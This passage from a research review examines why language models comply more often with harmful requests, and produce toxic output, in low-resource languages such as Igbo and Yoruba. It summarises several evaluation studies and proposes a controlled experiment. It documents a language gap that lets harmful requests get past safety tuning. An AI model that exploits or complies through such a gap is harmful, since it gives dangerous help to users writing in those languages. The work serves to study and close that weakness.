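Competence matters more clearly when the model has to refuse something. In most tests of harmful requests, a nonsensical reply counts as safe, which makes weak models look better than they are. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, avoided this by sorting replies into harmful, harmless and irrelevant ones. They then calculated two rates:

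$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

In nine high-resource languages, 0–2% of GPT-4's relevant replies were harmful, compared with 25–38% in the low-resource languages. At least 98% of its replies were relevant in the high-resource languages, but only 65–82% were in the low-resource ones. In Igbo, for example, 72% of replies were relevant and 38% of those were harmful, or about 27% of all replies.

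To find out where the difference came from, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on safety data that they had machine-translated into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They also tested Meta's own chat-tuned version of the model.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate: high-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
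| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the base model was nearly as unsafe in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. A large gap appeared only after tuning, even though they had used the same data, translated into every language. A shortage of safety data therefore cannot be the only cause of the gap in these experiments, although poor translations may have made the low-resource data less useful.

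The reward model may explain what went wrong in the reinforcement learning experiment. This separate model scores responses, and the main model is trained to favour those with higher scores. The reward model scored the right response higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance. This is the most direct support for the idea that a model fails to recognise harm in a language it barely knows.

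Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, where the model saw too little text in low-resource languages. They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. More multilingual text helped a little in general, but this experiment does not show that it helps low-resource languages catch up.

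The answer also depends on the measure. Multiplying the two average rates gives a rough share of all replies that were harmful. For Meta's chat version, the following rate was 90.8% in high-resource languages and 36.8% in low-resource ones, so the harmful share was about 32% and 21%, respectively. By that count, the model looks safer in the languages in which it is least competent. Toxicity tests can give a similar impression because incoherent text without rude words gets a low score. The scores would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported how many continuations made sense.

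Two other findings fit the idea that models are harder to make safe in languages they handle poorly. Üstün and colleagues had to use 3% refusal examples in Aya's training mix, rather than 0.5%, to reduce harmful answers sufficiently in Zulu and Gaelic, the two lowest-resource languages they evaluated. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that Llama 2 Chat was less safe than Vicuna, another open chat model, in English but safer in other languages. The researchers attribute this to Llama 2's stronger underlying model, but the two models were also tuned differently, so the comparison does not test that explanation.

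### A newer test in six languages

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench prompts in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A quarter of the prompts asked for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. The model reproduced English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so it looked safer in Yoruba only because it was worse at the language. Gaikwad dropped these prompts because they measured capability rather than safety.

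On the remaining 75 prompts, the model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies (9.3%) in the other five languages were unsafe. The gap therefore remains even when the model can attempt the prompts in every language.

The results do not show that weaker language competence made the replies unsafe. Hindi has far more web text than Yoruba, yet each had seven unsafe replies. Swahili and Bengali each had eight, and Tagalog had five. With so few replies, the test could easily miss a real difference between these languages. Gaikwad also points out that the test cannot separate the effects of limited pretraining text from those of translation errors, cultural framing and mistakes by the automatic judge. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies.

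### What harmful requests can tell us about rude output

The findings of Shen and colleagues and of Gaikwad cannot explain why a model would insult someone who asked for a recipe, because a harmless request contains no danger to recognise. They could apply after a mildly abusive opening, where the model has to notice the abuse to avoid continuing it.

English preference tuning also sharply reduced toxic wording in 17 languages, so in languages a model handles poorly, toxic wording seems easier to train away than compliance with harmful requests. But those 17 languages all have much more text than Igbo or Kamba, and toxic wording might be just as hard to train away as compliance in languages with so little text.

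Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, looked at whether models' safety changes with their ability. They fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages, then measured compliance with harmful requests. Compliance changed a great deal, but largely independently of the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge.

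In the two smallest Llama and Gemma models, compliance in the language of fine-tuning rose more when that language was higher-resource (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70). The other four models showed no significant relationship. Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied less in other languages than in English. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the rise after fine-tuning may reflect better writing in those languages, in which case greater skill would make a model more harmful. But their knowledge test was in English, so it did not measure how well each model knew Hindi or Irish.

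### Attempts to raise ability in one language

A direct test would be to improve a model's command of one language without changing its safety data, then measure whether toxicity falls. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) came close to this test when they trained Google's Gemma 3 further on Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and separately on Māori. The 4-billion-parameter version's average score on a set of Chichewa tests rose from 36.9 to 50.9.

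They measured toxicity only in English, though. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, where lower is better, Google's tuned model scored 0.35. The Chichewa model scored 4.79 before the team combined it with Google's model and 1.44 afterwards. The weights of the combined model are

$$M = G + 0.4\,(G_{\text{tuned}} - G) + 0.6\,(E - G)$$

where $G$ is Google's base model, $G_{\text{tuned}}$ is its tuned version and $E$ is the Chichewa model. Only 40% of the change that Google made in tuning goes into the result. Even if Zamir and colleagues had measured toxicity in Chichewa, they would have changed the model's language skills and its safety tuning at the same time.

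*FinGPT* also comes close to testing whether greater competence in a language reduces toxicity. The team gave BLOOM extra training in Finnish, which raised its accuracy on Finnish tests by 12 to 18 percentage points, but did not include this model in their toxicity results. Jain and colleagues tested models adapted to Hindi, Japanese and Dutch, but not the original models in the same languages.

Teaching a finished chat model more of a language would not cleanly test whether weaker competence makes output more toxic. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning safety-tuned models on new languages weakened their safety, even though the data was harmless. A rise in toxicity could therefore come from damage to the earlier safety tuning, and could hide any benefit of knowing the language better.

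### The missing test

Researchers could avoid this by improving a model's competence in the language before tuning it. For example, they could start with a base model that is weak in Swahili and make three versions: one unchanged, one trained further on Swahili text, and one trained further on the same amount of English text. They would then tune all three on identical preference and refusal data that contains no Swahili.

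The extra Swahili text should contain about the same share of toxic pages as the Swahili text the model was already trained on. Otherwise, toxicity might fall only because the new text is cleaner, as happened with GPT-2 in English.

Fluent speakers would rate the toxicity of each version's continuations of harmless Swahili openings, both before and after tuning, with all continuations cut to the same length. They would also mark continuations that made no sense. If toxicity fell in the Swahili version before tuning, better command of the language would be reducing it directly. If toxicity fell more in the Swahili version than in the others only after tuning, competence would be reducing it by making tuning more effective.

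The same experiment could help distinguish the three versions of the explanation. If the model misjudges words, it should rate Swahili insults as too mild before the extra training and more accurately afterwards. If its output drifts, toxic passages should cluster towards the end of long continuations, where the text has also stopped making sense. To test recognition of abuse, the researchers would add mildly abusive openings and check whether the extra Swahili training reduces toxicity more after these than after harmless ones.
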